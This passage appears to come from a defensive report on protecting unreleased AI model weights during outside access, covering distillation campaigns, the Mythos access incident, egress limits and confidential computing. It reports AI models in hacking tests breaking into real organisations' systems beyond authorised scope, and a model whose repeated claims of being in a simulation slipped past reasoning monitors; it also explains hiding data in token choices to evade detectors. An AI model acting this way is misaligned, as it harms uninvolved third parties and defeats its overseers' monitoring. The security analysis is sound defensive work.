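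The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total, and a thief could not run the model with those weights alone. The earlier layers are harder to recover because the model applies nonlinear operations between them, so the simple algebra does not work on them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for what they had taken.

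The attack matters a little more for auditors with AL2 access, which includes token probabilities. If an interface gave an auditor the complete list of probabilities for every token the model generated, the auditor could work out a width of 16,384 after roughly 16,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 1,000 tokens each, so no practical cap on queries would keep it secret. The width is a minor secret, though, and a company could simply tell the auditor. Gradients, which come with AL3 access, are more revealing in principle. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost exactly, but such methods do not work on commercial language models.

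### How distillation works

Distillation is a much more practical way to copy a model's abilities. The distiller only needs to train a model that performs about as well on the tasks they care about, which they can do without the original weights.

The distiller first writes questions that call for the skill it wants. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and keeps the best answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give those answers. If q is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer, training on N questions reduces

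loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(answer | question)

The training loss falls as the student model becomes more likely to give the same answers as the teacher. The student learns nothing directly about how the teacher would answer questions outside the training set, and a smaller student may be unable to match the teacher even on questions in the set.

A training set built from a model's answers can be quite small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive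 query.

Distillers also collect reasoning and grades. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which gave DeepSeek examples of how to reach an answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model trained with such grades can find its own ways to improve without copying the teacher's wording.

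### The campaigns against American models

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They described resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and systems that switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

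The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is different from saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August, so GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake.

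In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to the security policy site Lawfare.

Anthropic later reported a larger campaign by Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which the company counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than an ordinary customer might send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt.

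These counts come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic says it used network addresses and other request data to link the February campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to individual researchers. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip sales to China, so its view of how much they gained deserves more caution than its count of their queries.

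### The dispute over how much distillation helped

In July 2026, American officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique in AI development and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

They are right that distillation is standard. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the technique is also common in legitimate research. The objection is to how the Chinese companies got the answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and both its terms and OpenAI's restrict the use of answers to train competing models.

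It is harder to settle how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. We can't tell who is right by counting queries. A fair test would train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, but nobody has published one for the leading Chinese models.

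The dispute centres on Moonshot's Kimi K3. The US agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials made similar claims in July, AI researchers replied that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Scientific American reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5.

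Even if the agencies are right about K3, Moonshot still had to build and train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so it did not get a cheap duplicate of Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that relies on copying needs new answers whenever its rivals' models improve. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to it within 24 hours.

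### What a thief gets and what a distiller gets

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | An exact copy, including abilities the thief does not know about | An imitation of the skills the distiller asked about, usually weaker |
| Safeguards | The thief can train out refusals and leave out the filters | The distiller decides what safeguards the student has, but may not get the answers that the teacher refuses to give |
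| Cost | A break-in or a bribe, then computers to run the model | Queries, staff, a capable model to start from and computers to train it |
| Time | Ready once the thief has loaded it | Weeks or months of collecting answers and training |
| After discovery | The developer can do nothing about the copy | The developer can stop further queries but cannot take back the answers |

Queries are probably a small part of a distiller's costs. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges had cost ten cents, they would have cost $2.9 million in total, well under 1% of the price of a frontier training run. But the distiller also needs a strong model of its own and the chips to train it. A criminal group without these could do more with stolen weights than with a model's answers, because it would only have to run the weights.

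Safeguards may be lost whether a model is distilled or its weights are stolen. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections, because the distiller has no reason to copy them. Still, if the public model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, that explanation will not be among the answers used to train the distilled model. The distilled model might have learned it from another source or be able to work it out from general chemistry, but someone who stole the weights could retrieve whatever the original model had learned.

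These differences support the distinction in Hurel and colleagues' risk matrix between query access and the ability to read the weights. A company that gives an auditor a query interface instead of the weights themselves still risks having its model copied, but the copy would probably take longer to make and be less complete.

### Distillation by a small circle of users

A few named users of an unreleased model could not carry out a campaign like Alibaba's under a reasonable query cap. If ten auditors could each send 500 queries a day, they would need 5,760 working days, or about 23 years, to send 28.8 million. The host could also notice a sudden increase almost immediately, because the auditors' queries would not be mixed in with those of many other customers.

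The same ten auditors could, however, collect a smaller, well-chosen set of answers. In 20 working days they could collect 100,000, as many as in the attack that Google reported and 20 times as many as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. The host could lower the cap, but too low a cap could obstruct an auditor looking for a rare dangerous answer, who may need to ask the same question tens of thousands of times. Repeated answers to one question make a poor training set, so limiting the number of different questions might hinder a distiller more than it would hinder that kind of test.

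Audits can also look like distillation. Anthropic's warning signs are heavy use in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts, and an auditor who tests a model's hacking skills will produce both. The host would do better to compare the queries with an agreed test plan. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, but an auditor who unknowingly received worse answers might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

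The deeper access that auditors need would also make each answer more useful to someone training another model on it. A helpful-only version would answer requests that would otherwise be refused, so the training set would have fewer gaps. With token probabilities, they could train the new model on how likely each alternative token was, as well as on the token chosen.

The answers are also more useful to a copier before the model's release. Once a model is on sale, anyone willing to break the terms of use can try to distil it, so the main advantage of early access is time. The six months before GPT-4's release might have been long enough for a competitor to train a student model on its answers. If a company delays a release so that others can repair their software first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, an imitation with similar hacking skills could also leave them less time for repairs.

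That advantage is smaller if the company already sells a model closely related to the restricted one. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Anthropic's public Fable 5 was based on Mythos 5, which only a small number of enterprises could use. A distiller could copy many of the general skills from Fable. It would need access to Mythos mainly for abilities that Fable's safeguards held back, so a host has the most reason to limit answers that show those abilities.

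Rival laboratories have the strongest motive to distil an unreleased model, but how much they gain depends on how far behind they are. A laboratory with an equally good model would learn little from most answers, but a few thousand in its weakest subject might save it months of work. A contract can forbid competitors from training on the model's answers, but a breach is hard to prove afterwards, as the argument over Kimi K3 shows. Limiting what a rival can collect would be safer.

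## Stolen logins, contractors and faulty test environments

A cap on queries works only if the host knows who is sending them. Someone who borrows or steals a login can ask anything its owner could, and looks to the host like an approved user. Partners also run their own computers, such as those auditors use to test a model's hacking skills, and the host may not know how securely partners have set them up. In 2026 both problems led to incidents involving frontier models.

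### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and written working attacks. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic limited access to 12 named launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

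People outside the programme were using Mythos the same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models. They got in through a contractor's environment, apparently with help from a contractor's employee.

The public found out two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group had used the model regularly and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that the group still had access when the story appeared.

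Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the contractor's environment. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was continuing and the full scope of the access was unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published detailed findings since. According to The Next Web's later article on Anthropic's contractors, those involved took no weights. That answers the most serious question, but it doesn't establish how many people used the model, what they asked it, or whether a more dangerous group found the same route.

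The incident supports the security objection in one respect, because Anthropic tried to limit access to the model and outsiders were using it within a day. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so. He could still be right, since spies would not have shown a journalist what they were doing.

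In the earlier example of query-only partners, each partner had an assumed 2% chance per year of having its login misused. At that rate, 50 organisations would have a 64% chance of at least one misuse in a year, but only about 0.3% on the first day. A single incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, but 2% looks too low for a model that strangers are trying to find.

However, nobody has reported a loss of weights. The group could send Mythos questions only while it had access. If Anthropic had sent copies of the weights to 50 organisations, a single lapse could have caused a permanent leak, as it did for Mistral.

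It is also unclear whether Project Glasswing made the incident more likely. AI companies commonly hire contractors for work such as model testing, and Anthropic might have used the same contractor even if it hadn't shared Mythos with any partners. Anthropic's restrictions also kept out some defenders. The Discord group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

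### Credential compromise and lingering access

Hurel and colleagues use "credential compromise" for cases in which someone obtains a partner's login by deceiving its owner, breaking in or getting help from an insider. They use "access persistence" for a login that still works after the approved period has ended and so can be misused. They rate both as medium for queries and high for the computers that run the model, where access is hardest to detect and withdraw.

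The Mythos incident looks like credential compromise rather than lingering access, since the contractor's employee was reportedly still employed. Good examples of lingering access by evaluators are harder to find. Hurel and colleagues' example is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone, which is closer to carelessness than to a failure to revoke access that was no longer needed.

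The table covers the main controls for both problems. The judgements about Mythos are tentative because Anthropic has not explained exactly what the contractor was allowed to do.

| Control | How it works | Would it have mattered in the Mythos case? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | The user must have a small physical device to log in, so a stolen password is not enough | Probably not much, if an employee helped willingly |
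| Least privilege | Each login works only for the models that its owner's job requires | Yes, if the contractor had no need for Mythos |
| Expiry date | A login stops working on a set date unless someone renews it | Not on the first day, but it could have shortened the two weeks |
| Per-user logging | Each person has a separate login, and the host records and reviews what each one asks | It could have revealed the group sooner and shown whose login it used |
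| Security check on the partner | The developer examines the partner's defences before granting access | Perhaps, if the check covered contractors and found the gap |
| Duty to report breaches | The partner must tell the developer promptly about any break-in or misuse | Only if someone at the contractor knew and was willing to report it |

Hardware keys protect people's logins better than those of programs. Software that sends a model thousands of test questions usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use it from another computer, unless the host accepts it only from approved machines.

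Expiry dates limit the damage from a stolen login even if nobody notices the theft. A login stolen at a random point in its life keeps working for half of that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day login and half a day for a one-day login. A seven-day limit would have cut the Mythos group's two weeks of access to one week at most, provided nobody renewed the login.

Expiry is even more useful against lingering access, because nobody has to remember to cancel the login. If 50 partners each had 100 users, and staff forgot to cancel 1% of the logins when the work ended, 50 unmonitored logins would still work. A developer can have the same problem with its own staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort, begun in April, that reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights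 or customer data.

Better monitoring would probably have done the most to shorten the Mythos group's access. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams criticised Anthropic for failing to detect the group. He argued that a lack of first-rate monitoring would be "wildly irresponsible" if Mythos was as dangerous as the company's marketing implied. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the access from outside.

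Detecting the group might still have been difficult. If the group really avoided cybersecurity questions, a program that looks for hacking would have had little to flag. The host would have had a better chance of noticing the group by comparing each user's questions with the work the contractor had agreed to do. Separate logins also help, because when ten employees share one login, an eleventh person's questions are easy to miss and the host cannot tell which employee let that person in.

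A security check can find missing protections before a breach, and Verizon's breach figures suggest that many outside firms would have some to fix. But a check cannot reliably identify an employee who will later help a stranger. A duty to report may also fail in that case, because the person who knows about the misuse may be the one responsible for it. After an ordinary break-in at an auditor's office, however, prompt reporting could let the developer cancel the auditor's logins before the thief uses them.

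### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluator tests whether a model can break into computers by building an imitation network and asking the model to attack it. In remote testing, the model stays on the developer's machines and sends commands that the evaluator's computers carry out. If those computers are connected to the internet, the model can also attack real organisations.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. In the most serious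 case, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several AI companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) that Anthropic had by then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and that Irregular had built all four tests.

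Other companies had the same problem. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" after one of Meta's models hacked another company. He also quotes a news report that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time after determining that the systems were real. The same report links Irregular to a similar incident at OpenAI. One evaluator's mistakes therefore affected four leading AI companies, which shows that separate partners are less independent than they look when they share a supplier.

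Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, which is consistent with Anthropic's six in 141,006. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and some models attacked the real company. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so Irregular's explanation may not cover them all.

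The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test environment and gave the models internet access on purpose, to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

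Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that it was unclear what AISI and the developers each expected of tests with internet access. Irregular and Anthropic had also misunderstood each other about internet access. A written plan for each test, stating which connections are open and who is watching them, might have prevented the Irregular incidents and would have made AISI and the developers consider the risk in their tests.

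None of these incidents was weight theft. The models were following instructions from authorised testers, and they sent commands to the outside world but did not send copies of themselves. Anthropic said its tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and that Claude had not tried to copy itself out in the three incidents the company first disclosed. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems. At AISI, the models did not try to break out of the isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems. Any harm was to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

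The incidents are still evidence that evaluators can have serious security gaps. An open connection that a model can use by mistake could also help a thief steal data. A thief might take records of the model's answers from a test environment, or the API key for querying the model if the evaluator kept it there. The consequences would be far worse if the environment held a copy of the weights. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, whereas a thief could copy a terabyte over a fast connection in minutes or hours.

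AISI noticed its problem much sooner. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team detected unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But the team detected this through general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for watching the test as it happened. AISI also acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

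Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, so a general security check would probably not have ruled it out. The developer also needs to check the test environment before each test. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them with new practices for evaluators. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and the API key should stay outside them. Evaluators should verify these settings before every test, state what the model may attack, and monitor its actions so they can stop a run immediately.

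Hacking tests are difficult to monitor because they are supposed to contain attacks, and Irregular points out that ordinary security software flags most of what a model legitimately does in them. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Blocking outside connections is therefore a safer first defence than relying on a monitor to judge what the model is doing.

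Keeping evaluators out would not remove the problem, because Anthropic also found faulty settings in its internal tests, although none had let a model compromise anything outside. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The tests at AISI also produced useful information about Mythos 5, whose behaviour there Anthropic later judged severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

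Anthropic responded to the failures in Irregular's environment by giving another outsider, METR, more access. It agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, read a wide range of transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not need the weights for this work, but it will probably learn a lot about how Anthropic trains and tests its models.

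## How remote inference can be secured

In the Mythos incident and the faulty tests, the weights stayed on the developers' machines. A more determined thief would try to reach those machines, so a secured service needs several barriers between its users and the weights. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls partly on the principle of "assume breach", which means designing each barrier as though an attacker has already got past the others.

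### One query through a secured service

Suppose an auditor asks an unreleased model to look for a flaw in some software. The auditor logs in with a hardware key on an approved computer, so a stranger who has only the password can't get in. The login gives access only to the model under test and expires when the test ends.

A filter checks each question before it reaches the model. It rejects input that could make the host's software run an attacker's code, and it can block dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes subject filters that check questions and answers about weapons of mass destruction in real time. The company trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. An auditor measuring a model's dangers may need the host to switch off the subject filter, but can work with the malicious-code check on.

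The question then goes to the machine that holds the weights. This machine should have no internet connection, accept only text from the filter, and send back only text. RAND lists such separation among its controls, along with limits on who may enter the building. The separation stops, for example, a thief who has broken into the company's email from moving on to the model. Malicious code that gets past the filter can send data out only through the answers.

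Before the host sends the answer, another program checks its length, its subject and whether it might contain hidden data. The host also records who asked the question, when, and what the model answered. This log can't prevent misuse by itself, but staff who read it may notice that a stranger is using the auditor's login. The people who run the model should not be able to alter the log. It also needs strong protection against theft, because it will contain every dangerous answer the auditor has obtained.

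### How long a thief would need

Suppose a thief fully controls the machine that holds the weights but can send data out only through the connection that carries the answers. The time needed to steal the weights is their total size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each takes up about 1,000 GB. A party that receives 100 million tokens a day, at four bytes each, gets 0.4 GB a day. Even if the thief replaced every answer with a piece of the model, moving all of it would take 1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500 days, or almost seven years.

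An egress limit slows weight theft by capping how much data can leave the server. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that such a limit is fairly simple to enforce even if a thief controls the server. A limit of 100 million tokens a day would also be generous for outside testers, since ten auditors who each ask 500 questions a day and get 1,000-token answers receive only 5 million tokens. If the limit were set at 5 million, stealing the weights would take about 137 years.

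Compression shortens these times considerably. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied a thief who compresses the weights far more than a company normally would, then repairs the damage with further training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training data, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They also suggest that a larger model might still work at 0.1 bits per weight, but they base this on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model's abilities.

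Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times for models with 16 bits per weight. The one-terabyte model here has eight bits per weight, so its compression factor would be about half as large. They also assume that the host has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The last column of the table uses an illustrative p of 1%.

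| Bits per weight | Size of one trillion weights | Days needed at 0.4 GB a day | Chance that the host notices nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 2,500 | Almost zero |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1,250 | Almost zero |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 359 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 31 | 73% |

Heavy traffic weakens the limit even more than compression does. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. If all of it left through one connection, the limit would have to be at least that high, and a thief could take a one-terabyte model in a day. An unreleased model doesn't have the public's traffic, but the developer's own staff and AI agents may use it heavily. The host can keep the limit for outsiders low by giving them separate machines, though this requires another copy of the weights inside its data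 centre. The limit also has to cover all the outsiders together, since ten parties with 0.4 GB a day each could take the model in 250 days instead of 2,500.

A limit on the answers doesn't cover the machine's other connections. Backups, software updates, remote maintenance and the log also move data in or out, and a technician can carry out a drive. The host therefore needs to limit every connection and guard the drives. Spoken answers, images and video take up far more data than text, so a host that wants a tight limit might offer auditors only text unless their test requires other formats.

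The host can compress data too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used a small language model to shrink ordinary chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size before they left the machine. A host could then lower the limit to match, and the 359 days in the table would become almost 4,000. The researchers also tried a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the barrier attempts a problem and then gets answers to ten yes-or-no questions from a strong model inside, so only ten bits leave the machine. On easier tests, the weak model solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had previously got wrong, but on harder tests it solved only 7% to 38%, so the method is not ready for ordinary use.

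Anthropic described its egress controls as "preliminary" when it introduced them with Claude Opus 4. They can block traffic when unusual use of a connection suggests that someone may be taking the weights. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who controlled much of its network would find it very hard to take the weights before the company noticed. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing the weights of Anthropic's own models would take. Building the controls had an immediate benefit, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

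### Checking answers for hidden data

A careful thief would hide stolen data in ordinary sentences, because users would complain within minutes if raw data replaced every answer. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the thief can make the model choose one to encode a 0 or the other to encode a 1. The answer still makes sense to the reader, but an accomplice with the right program can recover the hidden bits.

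*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed replaying answers on a second server that the thief does not control. A language model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the host fixes the seed in advance, the second server can work out which token the model should have chosen. A different token may be a sign of tampering, but small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the choice without any tampering when two tokens are nearly tied.

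Rinberg and colleagues estimated that their method would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic from one model with 30 billion weights. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a company with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The second server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company must protect it too, but it has no users and needs to send out only alarms.

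Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule from Rinberg and colleagues on four open models. When the thief did not know the seed, the rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every honest stream of answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence from many answers, so the test raised an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. A policy that also counted suspicious tokens might have done better.

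Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer they multiply it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious choice of token and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 5% and λ is 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5 and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Three suspicious answers in a row would take it from 1 to more than 1,000. The actual system averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of suspicion, and sounds the alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the host goes on checking.

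The new method caught every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could look much more like an honest machine by hiding data only where two tokens were nearly tied. On one model, the method caught such a thief leaking 0.026 bits per token after about 85 answers. On another, it failed to catch one leaking 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

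That undetected rate is too low for stealing a whole model through a small channel. At 100 million tokens a day, even the version compressed to 144 GB would take more than a thousand years to steal. At a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day, the same version would take about five months. Low traffic therefore protects an unreleased model better than any of these detectors, as long as the host keeps the model away from busier connections.

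The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the questions resemble those the host used to calibrate its detector, and auditors deliberately ask unusual ones. A host that calibrated its detector on ordinary office work might get false alarms from a test of hacking skills, and would need to recalibrate it on harmless questions of the same kind.

### How confidential computing works

An egress limit slows a thief who already controls the machine. Confidential computing is meant to stop someone with that control from reading the weights at all. Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that on an ordinary machine, the operating system, the software that lets several customers share the machine, and the cloud company's administrative tools can all read the weights while the model runs.

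The hardware protects the approved program's memory by isolating the program in a secure enclave, which even the operating system cannot open, and by encrypting whatever the program writes to the memory chips. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in the enclave. Someone far away can check it before sending the enclave anything secret.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a design for such a service that uses attestation to decide when to release the key to the weights.

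1. The host copies the encrypted weights into the enclave, which cannot yet read them.
2. The enclave sends its attestation to a key service, together with a temporary public key. Anyone can use that key to lock a message, but only the enclave can unlock it.
3. The key service checks that the enclave is running the approved code. If so, it locks the key to the weights with the temporary key and sends it back.
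4. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but a thief with the model owner's administrator login could change its rules and request the key. The model owner can avoid this problem by running a key service on its own machine, but such a service is hard to build well. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key to stay inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the model. Keeping it offline would suit an unreleased model that outsiders test for only a few weeks.

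Their design allows the host to keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, since they are useless without the key. But at 0.030 bits per token, a rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect, an attacker could leak a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or nine fairly long answers. A thief who had already copied the encrypted file could then decrypt the whole model. An egress limit cannot prevent this because the key is so small, so it is safer to guard the encrypted copies almost as carefully as the decrypted ones.

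Attestation proves that the enclave is running a particular program, but that program might leak the weights. Everyone involved therefore needs to be able to read its source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. One way to confirm this is for each party to build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

### Which companies use it and what it costs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing on their clouds. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for AI, says its version will help run Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines, and that not even the people who built the system will be able to see users' conversations. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added this kind of encryption to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate system. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner,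 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

These services mainly advertise the privacy of users' data, but the same enclave can also protect the model's weights. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that this gives AI companies their own reason to adopt enclaves. NVIDIA has also begun selling to these companies directly. On 21 October 2026, it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on other companies' servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

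Protecting the chips appears to slow them only slightly. NVIDIA says its protected chips run models at up to 98% of their normal speed. At that speed, a host would need about 2% more chips to do the same work. This is the vendor's best result, and some models will probably slow down more. Large models also have to be spread across many chips, so the links between chips need protection too. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can encrypt the links among up to eight chips. Its newer Vera Rubin system does so for 72, according to VentureBeat.

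Checking that all this works is harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Some related tools are at an early stage. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that would tie weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

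### Attacks by people who can touch the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a small device between the processor and a memory chip and records the encrypted data passing between them. SC Media explains that the chips' encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. By comparing repeated results, an attacker can work out some of the secrets inside the enclave.

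The most valuable of these secrets is the key that signs attestations. An attacker who has it can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing by letting an attacker run AI workloads that appear protected but are not. A key service that accepted the false attestation would release the key to the weights.

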